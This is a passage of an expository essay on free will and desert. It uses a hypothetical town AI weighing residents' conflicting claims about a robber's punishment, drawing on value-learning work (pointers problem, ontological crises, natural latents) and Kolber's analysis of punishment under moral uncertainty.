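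With such a list, it would be nearly impossible to discover that nobody has free will. Latham accepts this, even for discoveries much stranger than determinism. Suppose that aliens called Dromes control all our thoughts and actions, and always have. He holds that we would still have free will, because a friend who steps on your foot on purpose would still differ from one who does so because somebody pushed her. But if Dromes don't actually exist, an imagined person controlled by one would not be free.

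Latham develops the theory further in the book *Indirect Freedom*. According to a summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, which announced the book in January 2026, the book defends both the conditional concept and the idea that an action can be free even if no conscious thought directly causes it. For example, if Jeremy carefully planned the robbery and then drove to the bank without consciously thinking about the driving, the drive could count as free because his earlier conscious decisions shaped it.

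### Objections to the conditional concept

Clark and colleagues think the results of Roskies and Nichols reflect a wish to keep holding people responsible. We have little reason to care whether people in an imaginary universe escape blame, but we do care whether people in ours do. They quote Roskies and Nichols, who call our actual moral responsibility "a non-negotiable intuition". On Clark and colleagues' view, people's concept of responsibility has no built-in fallback in case determinism is true. People instead change their criteria for responsibility when determinism threatens a conclusion they want to keep.

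The two theories are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same answers. Both explain, for example, why students became more compatibilist after reading that our own universe is deterministic. A better experiment would compare a man who robs a bank with a man who has French fries for lunch, each in our own world and in another determined world. The choice of world should matter about equally for both men if the concept is conditional, but more for the robber if people are protecting their ability to blame. It would also help to include the scientist, since Clark and colleagues have reported that a wish to praise can raise belief in free will too.

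The Dromes are a problem for Latham's more ambitious claim. Many people would say that if aliens had controlled Jeremy all his life, he didn't deserve prison, whatever was true of everyone else. In a later paper, *Indirect Compatibilism*, Latham grants that many people would probably conclude that we lack free will if they discovered an all-controlling demon, and he takes no position on whether they would be right. He also acknowledges having no data on fallbacks for anything other than determinism. The evidence therefore supports at most the step from undetermined control to ordinary reasoned choice.

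Skeptics can object to Latham's assumption that our practice of distinguishing free from unfree actions is in good order and should not be revised. Pereboom would agree that we need to distinguish a robber from a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint, since only the robber is likely to do it again. But he would say that we can do so without thinking that either deserves to suffer. Latham himself says that the practices he has in mind are much wider than moral responsibility. So even if "free will" would still apply to us after we discovered that determinism is true, basic desert might not survive. Ruth could fall back on reasoned choice when she talks about freedom and still hold that no one deserves to suffer unless they had undetermined control.

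Latham's theory is also about the concept that most people share, and Ruth may not share it. She has thought about free will more than her neighbours have and might reject any fallback, so the AI would have to ask her.

### What each pattern of answers would mean

The AI shouldn't talk Ruth out of her belief in undetermined control just to see whether her verdict changes. It can ask her what she would think of Jeremy if she became convinced that our world is determined, though Latham's results suggest that she may be unsure. It can also learn from residents who have changed their minds for reasons of their own, particularly if it knows what they thought before.

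In either case, the AI can reuse its earlier questions about desert, as long as it makes clear whether a determined robber lives in our world or in another one. The patterns below describe a resident who used to say that desert requires undetermined control. In some rows she gives up her belief in undetermined control. That change may be real or only imagined, and the AI should have less confidence in an imagined one.

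| What the resident says | What this suggests about her values |
|---|---|
| She gives up the belief and says that Jeremy deserves nothing, though she may still want him in prison for safety | Her belief in undetermined control was supporting her verdict about desert. Any remaining support for prison comes from other values. |
| She gives up the belief, still says that Jeremy deserves prison and excuses the addicted robber. Before the change, she excused robbers in other determined worlds | She probably has a conditional concept of desert. She prefers undetermined control as its basis but accepts reasoned choice if nobody has anything more. |
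| She gives the same answers about Jeremy and the addicted robber, but she always blamed robbers in other determined worlds | Reasoned choice was probably enough for her from the start, and she misdescribed her own standard. |
| She gives up the belief but says that Jeremy, the addicted robber and the manipulated robber all deserve prison, and she can't say why | A wish to punish may be doing most of the work. The AI should ask again when she is calmer before it treats this as one of her settled values. |
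| Her belief in undetermined control returns or grows stronger when she hears about a shocking crime | The wish to punish may be supporting the belief. Her belief is then weaker evidence that undetermined control exists, but she may still value retribution. |
| She gives up the belief and withdraws the prison sentence but not the prize, or the prize but not the sentence | She has different standards for punishment and credit, and the AI should record them separately. |
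| She gives up the belief and can't decide what Jeremy deserves | She may have a conditional concept, or she may not have thought the matter through. The AI should divide its credence between these possibilities. |
| Her belief hardly changes, and neither does her verdict | The test hasn't taken place, so this shows nothing about what the verdict depends on. |

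## Comparing desert claims when the parties disagree about what exists

After asking Ruth these questions, the town's AI may know fairly well what her verdict on Jeremy depends on, but it still has to decide how much that verdict should count. Ruth's claim is harder to weigh than Omar's because the AI agrees that people can respond to reasons but doubts that anyone has undetermined control.

The AI would face the same difficulty with anyone whose values refer to something the AI doesn't believe in. Researchers who study how AI systems could act on human values have written about this general problem, mostly without free will in mind.

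### The pointers problem

People value many things they can't observe. If you want a stranger in another country to be happy, you want her to be happy, not just to look happy in photographs. Her happiness is a latent variable in your world model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that most of what people value is like this, which creates a difficulty for any AI that tries to help them. Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't satisfy her. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what the AI should do for her.

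The pointers problem is the question of what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in somebody else's world model. Our concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree tells you something about the next. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing. As Wentworth describes it, an AI that uses the person's world model may make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, the things she values may not be defined there.

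Ruth wants Jeremy to serve a long sentence if he had undetermined control, and she would think the sentence unjust if he didn't. So the AI can't satisfy her by imposing the sentence and encouraging her to keep believing he had that control. It has to find something in its own view of Jeremy that her claim could refer to, or decide what to do with a claim that doesn't refer to anything.

### Mapping one world model onto another

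De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to translate an AI's values when it has replaced its world model. The AI's old values are a function U that assigns a number to each state in the old model. De Blanc constructs a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and values each new state s at U(φ(s)), the old value of the state it maps to. The map can also spread a new state over several old ones, with a probability for each.

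De Blanc finds φ by looking for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. If the AI translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the original model. The two models should also lead it to expect similar observations.

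De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the two old ends with the two new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

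The method works less well for Ruth. Suppose her world model contains three kinds of robber: those with undetermined control, those who deliberate normally but whose choices are determined by prior causes, and those who act under a compulsion. The AI's model contains only normal deliberation and compulsion. The compulsion categories match each other, but the AI's normal deliberation category matches Ruth's first two kinds equally well, because both kinds of robber would turn back if they saw a patrol car, and no observation tells them apart. If Ruth values punishing a robber with undetermined control at +10 and one without it at −10, weighting the two kinds equally gives Jeremy's punishment a value of 0.

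If Ruth had never thought about determined deliberation, her model would contain only two kinds of robber, and the map would match Jeremy with undetermined control. The same punishment would then be worth +10. It would be strange for Jeremy's sentence to depend on whether Ruth had considered that possibility. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and hoped mainly to interest others in the problem. The method applies only to models with finitely many states and is impractical to compute for large ones.

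In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables. Both agents' variables must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the variable, learning one observation doesn't help you predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that she can work it out from either observation alone.

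The temperature of a gas is an example. At equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from either of two widely separated portions of the gas (redundancy), and once you know it, observing the molecules in one portion gives you no more information about those in the other (mediation). Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either observation itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can recover her variable from each observation alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

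For Jeremy, the two observations could be his behaviour in the bank and his later account of it to the police. Reasons-responsiveness comes fairly close to satisfying redundancy, since he might show it both by watching the street for patrol cars and by explaining which risks he had considered. Mediation is more doubtful, because his memory and intelligence also affect both observations. Undetermined control fails redundancy, because neither observation shows whether prior causes settled his choice. Ruth could avoid this by assuming that everyone who deliberates normally has undetermined control. She could then infer it from either observation. A translation would pick out the right people by her standards, but it would do so by their responsiveness to reasons, which isn't what she says makes them deserve anything.

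### Learning that there are no ghosts

In a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021), Abram Demski doubts that translation is quite the right aim. When no good translation exists, Demski would rather the AI fail gracefully than use the least bad one. Demski proposes that the AI use world models that people themselves judge to be good at tracking what they care about. For example, you might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are better than you can, even if her theory of depression is very different from yours.

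Demski also makes the ghost example more realistic. In this version, you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways you might react, and Ruth could react in similar ways if she learned that nobody has undetermined control.

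| Reaction | After learning there are no ghosts | After learning there is no undetermined control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the values and drop the explanation | You still think that lying and murder are wrong. | Ruth still thinks that Jeremy deserves prison and the scientist deserves her prize. |
| Drop every value that the belief explained | You still enjoy beauty and dancing but no longer care much about truth or family. | Ruth thinks that nobody deserves punishment or prizes, though she may want both for their effects. |
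| Keep some values and drop others | You ask what you would have valued anyway and where the belief in ghosts distorted your values. | Ruth might keep the scientist's credit and give up the idea that Jeremy should suffer, or the reverse. |

Demski thinks that someone in Ruth's position needs philosophical help to work out how to change her values, and that her instinctive response shouldn't count as revealing what those values really were. That is a reason for the AI not to choose a reaction on Ruth's behalf, and not to rely on whatever she says at first. Unfortunately, the town may need a sentencing policy before she has worked this out.

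### Six extra years for Jeremy

Suppose that the town has agreed on a prison term long enough to protect the public, and that some residents want Jeremy to serve six more years because he deserves them. The extra years would protect nobody. The AI gives each resident's claim a number, which is positive if the resident wants the extra years and negative if the resident opposes them:

- For Ruth, the extra years are worth +10 if Jeremy had undetermined control and −10 if he didn't, because then they would be a serious injustice.
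- For Omar, they are worth +6 if Jeremy was reasons-responsive and −10 if he wasn't.
- For their skeptical neighbour, they are worth −10 whatever kind of control he had.

The AI's credence is 0.1 that Jeremy had undetermined control and 0.95 that he was reasons-responsive. Omar's claim is therefore worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = +5.2. Adding the skeptic's −10 gives −4.8, so the AI will recommend the extra years only if Ruth's claim is worth more than 4.8. There are at least five ways to treat her claim.

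| Treatment of Ruth's claim | Calculation | Value of her claim | Total for all three | Extra years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's credence in undetermined control (0.1) | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 | −8 | −12.8 | No |
| Use her own credence (0.9) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 | +8 | +3.2 | Yes |
| Substitute reasons-responsiveness | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 | +9 | +4.2 | Yes |
| Drop the claim | None | 0 | −4.8 | No |
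| Read it as conditional, with reasons-responsiveness as the fallback | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 | +9.1 | +4.3 | Yes |

(The calculation in the last row assumes that Jeremy has undetermined control if anyone does. The 9 in it is the value of the claim with reasons-responsiveness substituted.)

Jeremy, the robbery and the three residents are the same in every row. Only the treatment of Ruth's claim differs, and that determines whether Jeremy spends six more years in prison.

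The payoffs are invented, and adding them up assumes that ten points mean the same to Ruth as to the skeptic. Nobody knows how to check this. Szabo and Modgil (2025) point out in *Accounting for Context* that moral theories can differ greatly in the stakes they assign, so that an absolute prohibition on torture may count ten times as heavily as a utilitarian's objection to the same act. If Ruth's numbers were half as large, her claim would never be worth more than 4.55, and none of the five treatments would produce the extra years.

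The example also gives each view one supporter. If the town split among the three positions as respondents to the PhilPapers survey did, with compatibilists outnumbering skeptics by about five to one, all five treatments would lead to the extra years. The choice of treatment matters most when the other claims are nearly balanced.

### Using the AI's credence

Ruth has told the AI that she would consider the extra years a serious injustice if Jeremy lacked undetermined control. The AI thinks he probably lacked it. If it recommends the extra years out of respect for her, it is probably doing something she would condemn if she knew the facts. When we help people, we normally act on our own beliefs rather than theirs. If a friend asks for the glass of water on the table and you know it is poisoned, you don't hand it over just because she thinks it is safe.

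The poison could be tested, but there is no agreed test for undetermined control. An AI that uses its own credence lets its opinion on a disputed philosophical question determine how it counts Ruth's values. She asked for a longer sentence, but the AI counts her claim against one almost as heavily as it counts the skeptic's. Even a completely undecided AI would refuse the extra years, because Ruth's claim would be worth 0. The total is positive only if the AI's credence in undetermined control is above 0.74.

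Whether Ruth would accept this treatment depends on whom she trusts. Demski's psychiatrist example works because the patient has reason to think the psychiatrist is better at detecting depression. Ruth might similarly trust the AI about neuroscience but still doubt that it is a better judge of whether people are the sources of their choices.

An experiment would favour this treatment if the verdict disappeared along with the belief, since Ruth would then have meant her condition literally. The −10 also needs checking. She may think only that Jeremy wouldn't deserve the extra years, not that imposing them would be as unjust to him as deserved punishment would be just. If she valued punishing him when he lacked undetermined control at 0 instead of −10, her claim would be worth +1 by the AI's credence, and the total would be −3.8.

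### Using Ruth's own credence

The best argument for using each person's own beliefs comes from bargaining. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people with different beliefs who jointly obtain a machine to act for both of them. They will want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one of them without being made worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

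In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that gave their interests fixed weights wouldn't follow it.

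Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed. If the tint is red, Alice's weight rises to nine times Bob's, as if she had won a bet with him. A later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), specifies that the machine should update each person's beliefs on what it observes. So if the town's AI learned of new evidence for determinism, it could lower Ruth's credence by as much as she would think right.

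The argument has a serious weakness when applied to Ruth. Alice and Bob expect different observations, so one of them will lose the bet. Ruth and the AI expect Jeremy to behave the same way whether or not he had undetermined control, so no observation will ever count against her, and she keeps her full weight even if she is wrong. Jeremy would also serve the six years without being a party to the bargain.

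Confident people also gain influence under this treatment. If Ruth's credence were 0.7, her claim would count for +4 and the total would be −0.8. By reporting 0.9 instead, she gets Jeremy six more years. Critch acknowledges that people might misreport their beliefs but leaves the problem for later work. Critch also notes that a Pareto optimal policy isn't necessarily fair, since a machine that served only one of the two people would also be Pareto optimal.

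The proof assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and no longer want to change their own. The AI should therefore be more willing to use Ruth's credence if she has considered its evidence and still disagrees, and less willing if a wish to punish is strengthening her belief.

### Substituting reasons-responsiveness

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for substitution using the example of an imaginary species that values warmth. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some people despair because there is "really" no heat, even though their water is as warm as it was before. The article argues that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default go on valuing it under its new description. Arbital calls this rescuing the utility function and gives moral responsibility as one example of something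 people may need to rescue.

On this view, Ruth has always cared about the difference between Jeremy and a man who robs a bank because someone is threatening his children. She called the difference undetermined control, but it turned out to be a capacity to respond to reasons. Arbital suggests asking what someone would have thought if she had grown up knowing the truth without being told to be upset about it. If Ruth had grown up taking deterministic physics for granted, she might well have blamed robbers as readily as Omar does.

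The obvious objection to substitution is that the AI counts Ruth as supporting a view she rejected, which is worse than ignoring what she said. She has heard of reasons-responsiveness and has said that it isn't enough. Her claim would also add 9 to the case for the extra years, while Omar, who actually holds the view, adds only 5.2.

Arbital's own discussion partly supports this objection. Suppose the imaginary species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had developed a moral theory about it. Once they learned that caloric didn't exist, it would be silly to look for the most similar fluid and value that instead. They should start again from their original feelings about warmth. Arbital's discussion recommends this approach when a moral theory grew out of a factual mistake, but is more tentative about theories that didn't.

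It isn't obvious which kind of theory Ruth has. If she thinks desert requires undetermined control because she always assumed that people had it, the AI can go back to her earlier feelings about Jeremy, which may not require it. But if the consequence argument persuaded her, her reasoning never relied on anyone having such control, so learning that nobody has it wouldn't reveal a mistake to correct.

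Substitution makes the most sense if Ruth misdescribed her own standard. The AI would have good evidence of this if she had always blamed robbers in imaginary determined worlds but excused the addicted robber. It would then be correcting her description of her values rather than replacing her values.

### Dropping the claim

If no translation is faithful, the AI could leave Ruth's claim out. This at least avoids attributing to her a view that she doesn't hold. It also seems right if the claim has no coherent meaning. For example, the AI couldn't act on a wish that Jeremy serve a number of years that is both square and prime, because no such number exists. Some skeptics think that the idea of being the ultimate source of one's own choices is also incoherent.

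However, the AI gives undetermined control a credence of 0.1, so it presumably understands what Ruth means. She values this control, and the AI can describe its absence, so it should ask what she thinks about Jeremy if the control is absent. She has already answered that question, and dropping her claim ignores her answer.

Zero isn't neutral either. Ruth's claim is worth −8 points by the AI's credence and 8 points by her own, so zero matches neither. When the AI drops the claim, Omar and the skeptic decide the matter without her, and she might reasonably ask why she should accept the result. If the AI dropped every claim that depends on something it doubts, religious residents would lose their say on many other questions too.

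The AI would have better grounds for dropping the claim if Ruth contradicted herself every time it explained the story again. Even then, it should tell her it has dropped the claim and let her make another.

### Reading the claim as conditional

Ruth may want desert to depend on undetermined control if anyone has it, and on reasoned choice if nobody does. Some evidence suggests that many people's concept of free will has such a fallback, although participants in Latham's study were unsure in exactly the cases that would have confirmed it. If Ruth has one, reading her claim as conditional fits both what she says now and what she would say if she agreed with the AI. It also makes the AI's credence in undetermined control matter much less. If that credence fell from 0.1 to 0, her claim would fall only from +9.1 to +9.

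Van Inwagen is a real libertarian with something like this attitude. He said that he would become a compatibilist if science showed that determinism was true. He would keep his belief in free will and give up Beta, the rule of inference in his own consequence argument. John Martin Fischer criticises this as "metaphysical flip-flopping" in a chapter of *Free Will and Theism* (2016), edited by Kevin Timpe and Daniel Speak. He argues that a discovery about physics is no evidence against Beta, so if there would be a good reason to reject the rule after the discovery, there must be one already. Fischer concludes that van Inwagen should either become a compatibilist now or accept that physicists could show that nobody is responsible for anything.

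Todd and Rabern, in *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism*, defend flip-flopping with a comparison to consciousness. A dualist thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical world. If an oracle told her that everything is physical, she would give up dualism but still believe that she is conscious. Todd and Rabern argue that she can admit this without weakening her case for dualism today, and that a libertarian can make the same kind of admission about free will.

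The AI can learn from this dispute without settling it. Someone who would flip-flop would still say that Jeremy deserves prison if the world turned out to be determined, so her claim comes to about the same number as a conditional one. But a person with a conditional concept has allowed for determinism all along, whereas a flip-flopper would be admitting that her theory was wrong. Todd and Rabern think the conditional reading fits incompatibilist philosophers badly, because those philosophers argue from principles that are supposed to hold however the physics turns out. If Ruth has thought about the consequence argument as carefully as those philosophers have, the AI may be describing an ordinary resident's view instead of hers.

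She may also have no fallback if determinism is true. Cain (2019) observes in *Free Will, Resiliency and Flip-flopping* that many philosophers are certain that we are responsible but regard determinism as an open question. They would keep their belief in responsibility if determinism proved true. According to Fischer, other libertarians accept that a discovery in physics could overturn that belief. Both groups give the same answers about Jeremy today, so the AI can't tell them apart without asking what they would say if determinism were true.

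Even if Ruth has a fallback, it may be worth less to her than undetermined control. The calculation above uses the full +10 for punishing a robber who merely responded to reasons. If she valued that at only +5, her claim would be worth about +4.8, which nearly cancels the other two. The calculation also assumes that Jeremy has undetermined control if anyone does. Suppose instead that the AI has a credence of 0.2 that some people have it, and that Jeremy has only an even chance of being one of them. Ruth would think it unjust to punish him if other people had it and he didn't, so her claim would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = +7.2, and the total would be +2.4.

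This treatment would gain support if Ruth excused robbers in other determined worlds but continued to blame Jeremy after accepting that our own world is determined.

### When the AI is unsure how to read a claim

Three of the treatments can be read as guesses about Ruth's values. She may mean her condition literally, she may have misdescribed it, or she may have a fallback. The AI can give each possibility a credence and take the weighted average of the results. If it is split evenly between a literal condition (−8) and a full fallback (+9.1), her claim is worth +0.55, which is too little for Jeremy to serve the extra years. The AI would have to be about 75% sure that she has the fallback to recommend them, and it will seldom be that sure without asking her.

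The AI can't treat the other two options in this way. Whether to use Ruth's own credence, or to leave out claims that it can't translate, is a question about how to be fair to people who disagree. The AI would still have to decide it even if Ruth answered every question about Jeremy clearly. It seems best for the residents to agree on a rule for such cases before they know whose claims it will weaken.

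Whatever the rule is, the AI should apply it the same way to every sentence it compares. Szabo and Modgil studied systems that give moral theories different weights for different actions, because some theories' evaluations are less reliable in some circumstances. They found that such a system can choose an action that every theory ranks below another one. Suppose that four years in prison are worth 10 to Ruth and 2 to Omar, and that two years are worth 8 to Ruth and 1 to Omar. If the AI gives Ruth a weight of 0.1 and Omar 0.9 when it evaluates four years, the result is 2.8. If it gives them equal weights when it evaluates two years, the result is 4.5, so it recommends two years even though both of them prefer four. Szabo and Modgil think this can be acceptable when there is a good reason for the different weights, but Ruth's belief in undetermined control is equally doubtful whichever sentence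 the AI is considering.

### What everyone can endorse without translation

The residents agree on some rules that the AI can adopt without deciding what to do about undetermined control. The clearest is that the town shouldn't punish people for crimes they didn't commit. If the police arrest a man who was at home during the bank robbery, neither Ruth nor Omar needs to ask what kind of control he had, because he didn't commit it.

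For both of them, the reason is desert. The skeptic agrees that the innocent man doesn't deserve prison, but she thinks the same about Jeremy, so this can't be why she treats the two men differently. She might instead say that imprisoning the innocent makes everyone less safe, or that nobody may use someone who poses no threat as a means of frightening others.

| Rule | Reason for Ruth and Omar | Reason for the skeptic |
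|---|---|---|
| Don't punish people who didn't commit the crime | They did nothing to deserve it. | It harms people who are no danger, and everyone would have to fear it. |
| Don't punish a clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint | The threat excuses her, so she doesn't deserve it. | She is no more likely than anyone else to help rob another bank. |
| Compensate the tellers for what they suffered | They deserve it because of what happened to them. | The same, since this kind of desert doesn't require them to be responsible for anything. |

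The rule about the clerk requires a distinction between coerced and uncoerced actions, and people will need that distinction whatever physicists discover. Latham compares it to the difference between water and ice. Both are H2O, but a customer who asks for a glass of water doesn't want a glass of ice. Similarly, even if prior causes determined what both Jeremy and the clerk did, the town would still have good reason to respond to them differently.

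People who agree on a rule may still disagree about its exceptions. Suppose an angry crowd will burn down part of the town unless the court convicts somebody, and the only person in custody is the man who was at home. Ruth and Omar can object that he doesn't deserve it, however many houses the conviction would save. If the skeptic supports the rule only because it keeps people safe, she has to weigh the harm to him against the harm from the fire. If she thinks nobody may use a harmless person in this way, she can refuse as firmly as they do. The AI should therefore record each resident's reason along with the rule.

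## Deciding on punishment when desert is uncertain

Three of the five ways of treating Ruth's claim gave Jeremy six more years in prison, even though the AI doubted that he had the kind of control Ruth cares about. Those calculations measured what the residents wanted. But if the residents are wrong about desert, Jeremy will spend those six years in prison for nothing, so the town also has to decide how sure it must be that he deserves them.

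In the United States, a jury may convict only if the prosecution has proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime. Some philosophers and lawyers think that anyone who wants to punish an offender because he deserves it should be about as sure that people can deserve punishment at all. They mainly have in mind retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers' desert justifies punishing them, apart from any good the punishment does.

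### The epistemic argument

Derk Pereboom suggested an argument of this kind in *Living without Free Will* (2001). The following year, Richard Double used one against libertarians. He called it hard-hearted to hold that people deserve blame only for undetermined choices and that we should go on blaming people, while accepting that there is very little evidence that anyone makes such choices. His reason was that we would say the same of someone who punished a man with little evidence that he had committed the crime. In 2009, Benjamin Vilhauer argued that retributive punishment requires proof of free will beyond a reasonable doubt, a requirement that is also a problem for compatibilists.

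Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, sets out what philosophers now call the epistemic argument. Slightly shortened, it goes as follows:

1. Legal punishment harms people, so its justification must meet a high standard. If there is a significant chance that the justification is unsound, then punishing is seriously wrong, unless something outweighs this.
2. Retributivists justify punishment by assuming that people can have basic desert.
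3. So if the case for that assumption doesn't meet the high standard, retributive punishment is seriously wrong, with the same qualification.
4. The libertarian and compatibilist arguments for the assumption face powerful objections that nobody has resolved, and they fall far short of the standard.
5. Therefore, retributive punishment is unjustified.

The argument doesn't require free will skepticism to be true. Ruth could think that Jeremy probably had undetermined control and still accept every step, because thinking it probable may not be enough to justify sending a man to prison.

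Some retributivists think the burden of proof lies on those who deny responsibility. Stephen Morse, a compatibilist, says that anyone who rejects common sense should have to meet the most demanding standard, and that he will go on believing in responsibility until someone gives an argument everyone would accept. Caruso replies that this attitude might be reasonable toward the existence of the external world, but that nobody is imprisoned because of that belief. He follows Michael Corrado in saying that when a mistake would do practical harm, that harm should determine who has to prove what. A newspaper, for example, should check a tip more carefully if publishing it could end somebody's career.

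Caruso compares his approach to the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which calls for protective measures even before scientists have fully established a danger. In criminal justice, caution can support either leniency or imprisonment, since releasing a robber may also be dangerous. But Jeremy's six extra years would protect nobody, so in his case caution supports only leniency.

### Kolber's nine propositions

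Free will is not the only thing a retributivist has to be right about. Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, lists nine propositions that a typical retributivist must believe before punishing a particular person. For Jeremy, they are roughly these:

1. People ordinarily have free will and anything else that moral responsibility requires.
2. People who do serious wrong deserve to suffer or be punished for it.
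3. We can find out enough about Jeremy's life to judge what he deserves.
4. The state may punish people who deserve it, and may make its citizens support the institutions that do so.
5. Jeremy robbed the bank.
6. Robbing it was morally wrong and not just illegal.
7. The police and the courts treated him fairly enough.
8. The costs of punishing him don't vastly exceed the value of giving him what he deserves.
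9. Punishment should be proportional to the wrong, and this sentence is proportional, or at least not too severe.

If a retributivist is 95% confident in each of the nine propositions and they are independent, her confidence that all nine are true is 0.95⁹, or 63%. With 90% confidence in each it would be 39%, and with 99% it would be 91%. Kolber also imagines a "hardcore-but-reasonable" retributivist who is 90% sure about free will and 95% sure about each of the other eight propositions, which makes him just under 60% confident that all nine are true.

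Kolber has good reasons for doubting some items on the list, though it may seem easy to be 95% sure of most of them. The third, for example, raises the question of how much of a person's life should count. If Jeremy has already suffered a lot, or has done many good deeds that nobody rewarded, he may deserve no further suffering. But on that view, people could save up good deeds and then commit a crime without deserving any punishment. Courts avoid the problem by focusing on the crime, but Kolber thinks there is little reason to do this besides convenience.

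Kolber thinks the ninth proposition may be the most doubtful. People in different cultures largely agree that murder deserves more punishment than theft, but they disagree about how much either deserves. Around 1999, convicted offenders served an average of five months in the Netherlands, 29 months in the United States and 140 months in Colombia. Unless the crimes differed enormously, the average time served in at least two of those countries must have been far from what offenders deserved.

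The 63% is the retributivist's confidence that Jeremy's punishment is justified on retributive grounds, which may differ from her confidence that he should go to prison. If she doubts the second proposition because she is inclined to think prisons exist to prevent crime, then preventing crime may be a different reason for her to imprison him.

### When the doubts overlap

Multiplying the nine numbers assumes that the propositions are independent of one another. Galoob argues in *Kolber's Teaser* that this assumption is false, and gives an example from American football. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning the Super Bowl, and its quarterback has a 50% chance of being named the game's most valuable player. The chance of both is much higher than 25%, because the award nearly always goes to someone on the winning team.

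Suppose Omar is 90% sure that people have free will and 86% sure that wrongdoers deserve punishment. He also thinks that nobody could deserve punishment without free will, which means that if the claim about desert is true, the claim about free will is too. His confidence in both together is therefore 86%. Multiplying the two figures would give 77%, but that would treat the claims as independent.

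If someone is 95% sure of each of the nine propositions, her confidence that all nine are true could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. It is 95% if the propositions are either all true or all false, 63% if they are independent, and 55% if at most one can be false, because then the nine doubts of 5% add up to 45%.

Kolber anticipated the objection. He asks readers how confident they are in each proposition *given that the earlier ones are true*. Multiplying confidences of that kind is always correct, however closely the propositions are connected. Omar's confidence in desert, given free will, is 0.86 ÷ 0.90, or about 96%, and multiplying this by 0.90 gives 86% again. (Kolber says that asking the question in this way makes the propositions independent. It doesn't, but the multiplication works anyway.)

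Galoob's objection shows that 95% may be too low for the later propositions, but not that Kolber's method is wrong. If Omar were 95% sure about free will and 98% sure of each later proposition given the earlier ones, his overall confidence would be 81%.

Galoob also suggests that a retributivist could keep the general propositions separate from the ones about Jeremy, because justifying the practice of punishment and justifying a particular sentence may be different tasks with different standards. He isn't sure that this works. Even if it does, a six-year prison sentence that Jeremy doesn't deserve is just as undeserved whether the mistake lies in the practice or in his trial.

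### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be our credence that Jeremy deserves the punishment. Suppose that punishing someone who doesn't deserve it is *k* times as bad as sparing someone who does, and that nothing else has any cost. If sparing a deserving person has a cost of 1, then:

- Punishing Jeremy has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *k*.
- Sparing him has an expected cost of *p*.

Punishing him is better only if (1 − *p*) × *k* is less than *p*, so *p* must be greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

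The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that *k* is 10, we should punish only if our credence is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which would require 0.99. (Both men were counting people, so it takes some interpretation to get a value of *k* from what they wrote. In an actual court, the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions also depends on how many of the defendants are guilty.)

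We can also work backwards from a credence to the largest *k* that would allow punishment.

| Confidence in the nine propositions | Confidence in all of them | Punish only if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in each, independent | 39% | 0.6 |
| 90% in free will, 95% in each of the others, independent | 60% | 1.5 |
| 95% in each, independent | 63% | 1.7 |
| 95% in free will, 98% in each later one given the earlier ones | 81% | 4.2 |
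| 99% in each, independent | 91% | 10.6 |
| 95% in each, all standing or falling together | 95% | 19 |

A retributivist who is 63% confident that Jeremy deserves punishment can punish him only if she thinks undeserved punishment is less than 1.7 times as bad as letting a deserving man go. Very few people who care about reasonable doubt would accept that ratio. Someone who is 99% sure of each claim involved just passes Blackstone's test, but Kolber doubts that anyone could reasonably be so sure.

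The town's AI would have trouble with the first proposition alone. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 that reasons-responsiveness is enough for basic desert, 0.2 that desert requires undetermined control, and 0.2 that nothing human beings have is enough. Its earlier credences were 0.95 that Jeremy was reasons-responsive and 0.1 that he had undetermined control. Its credence that he had the control that basic desert requires is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.59, before it considers the other eight propositions.

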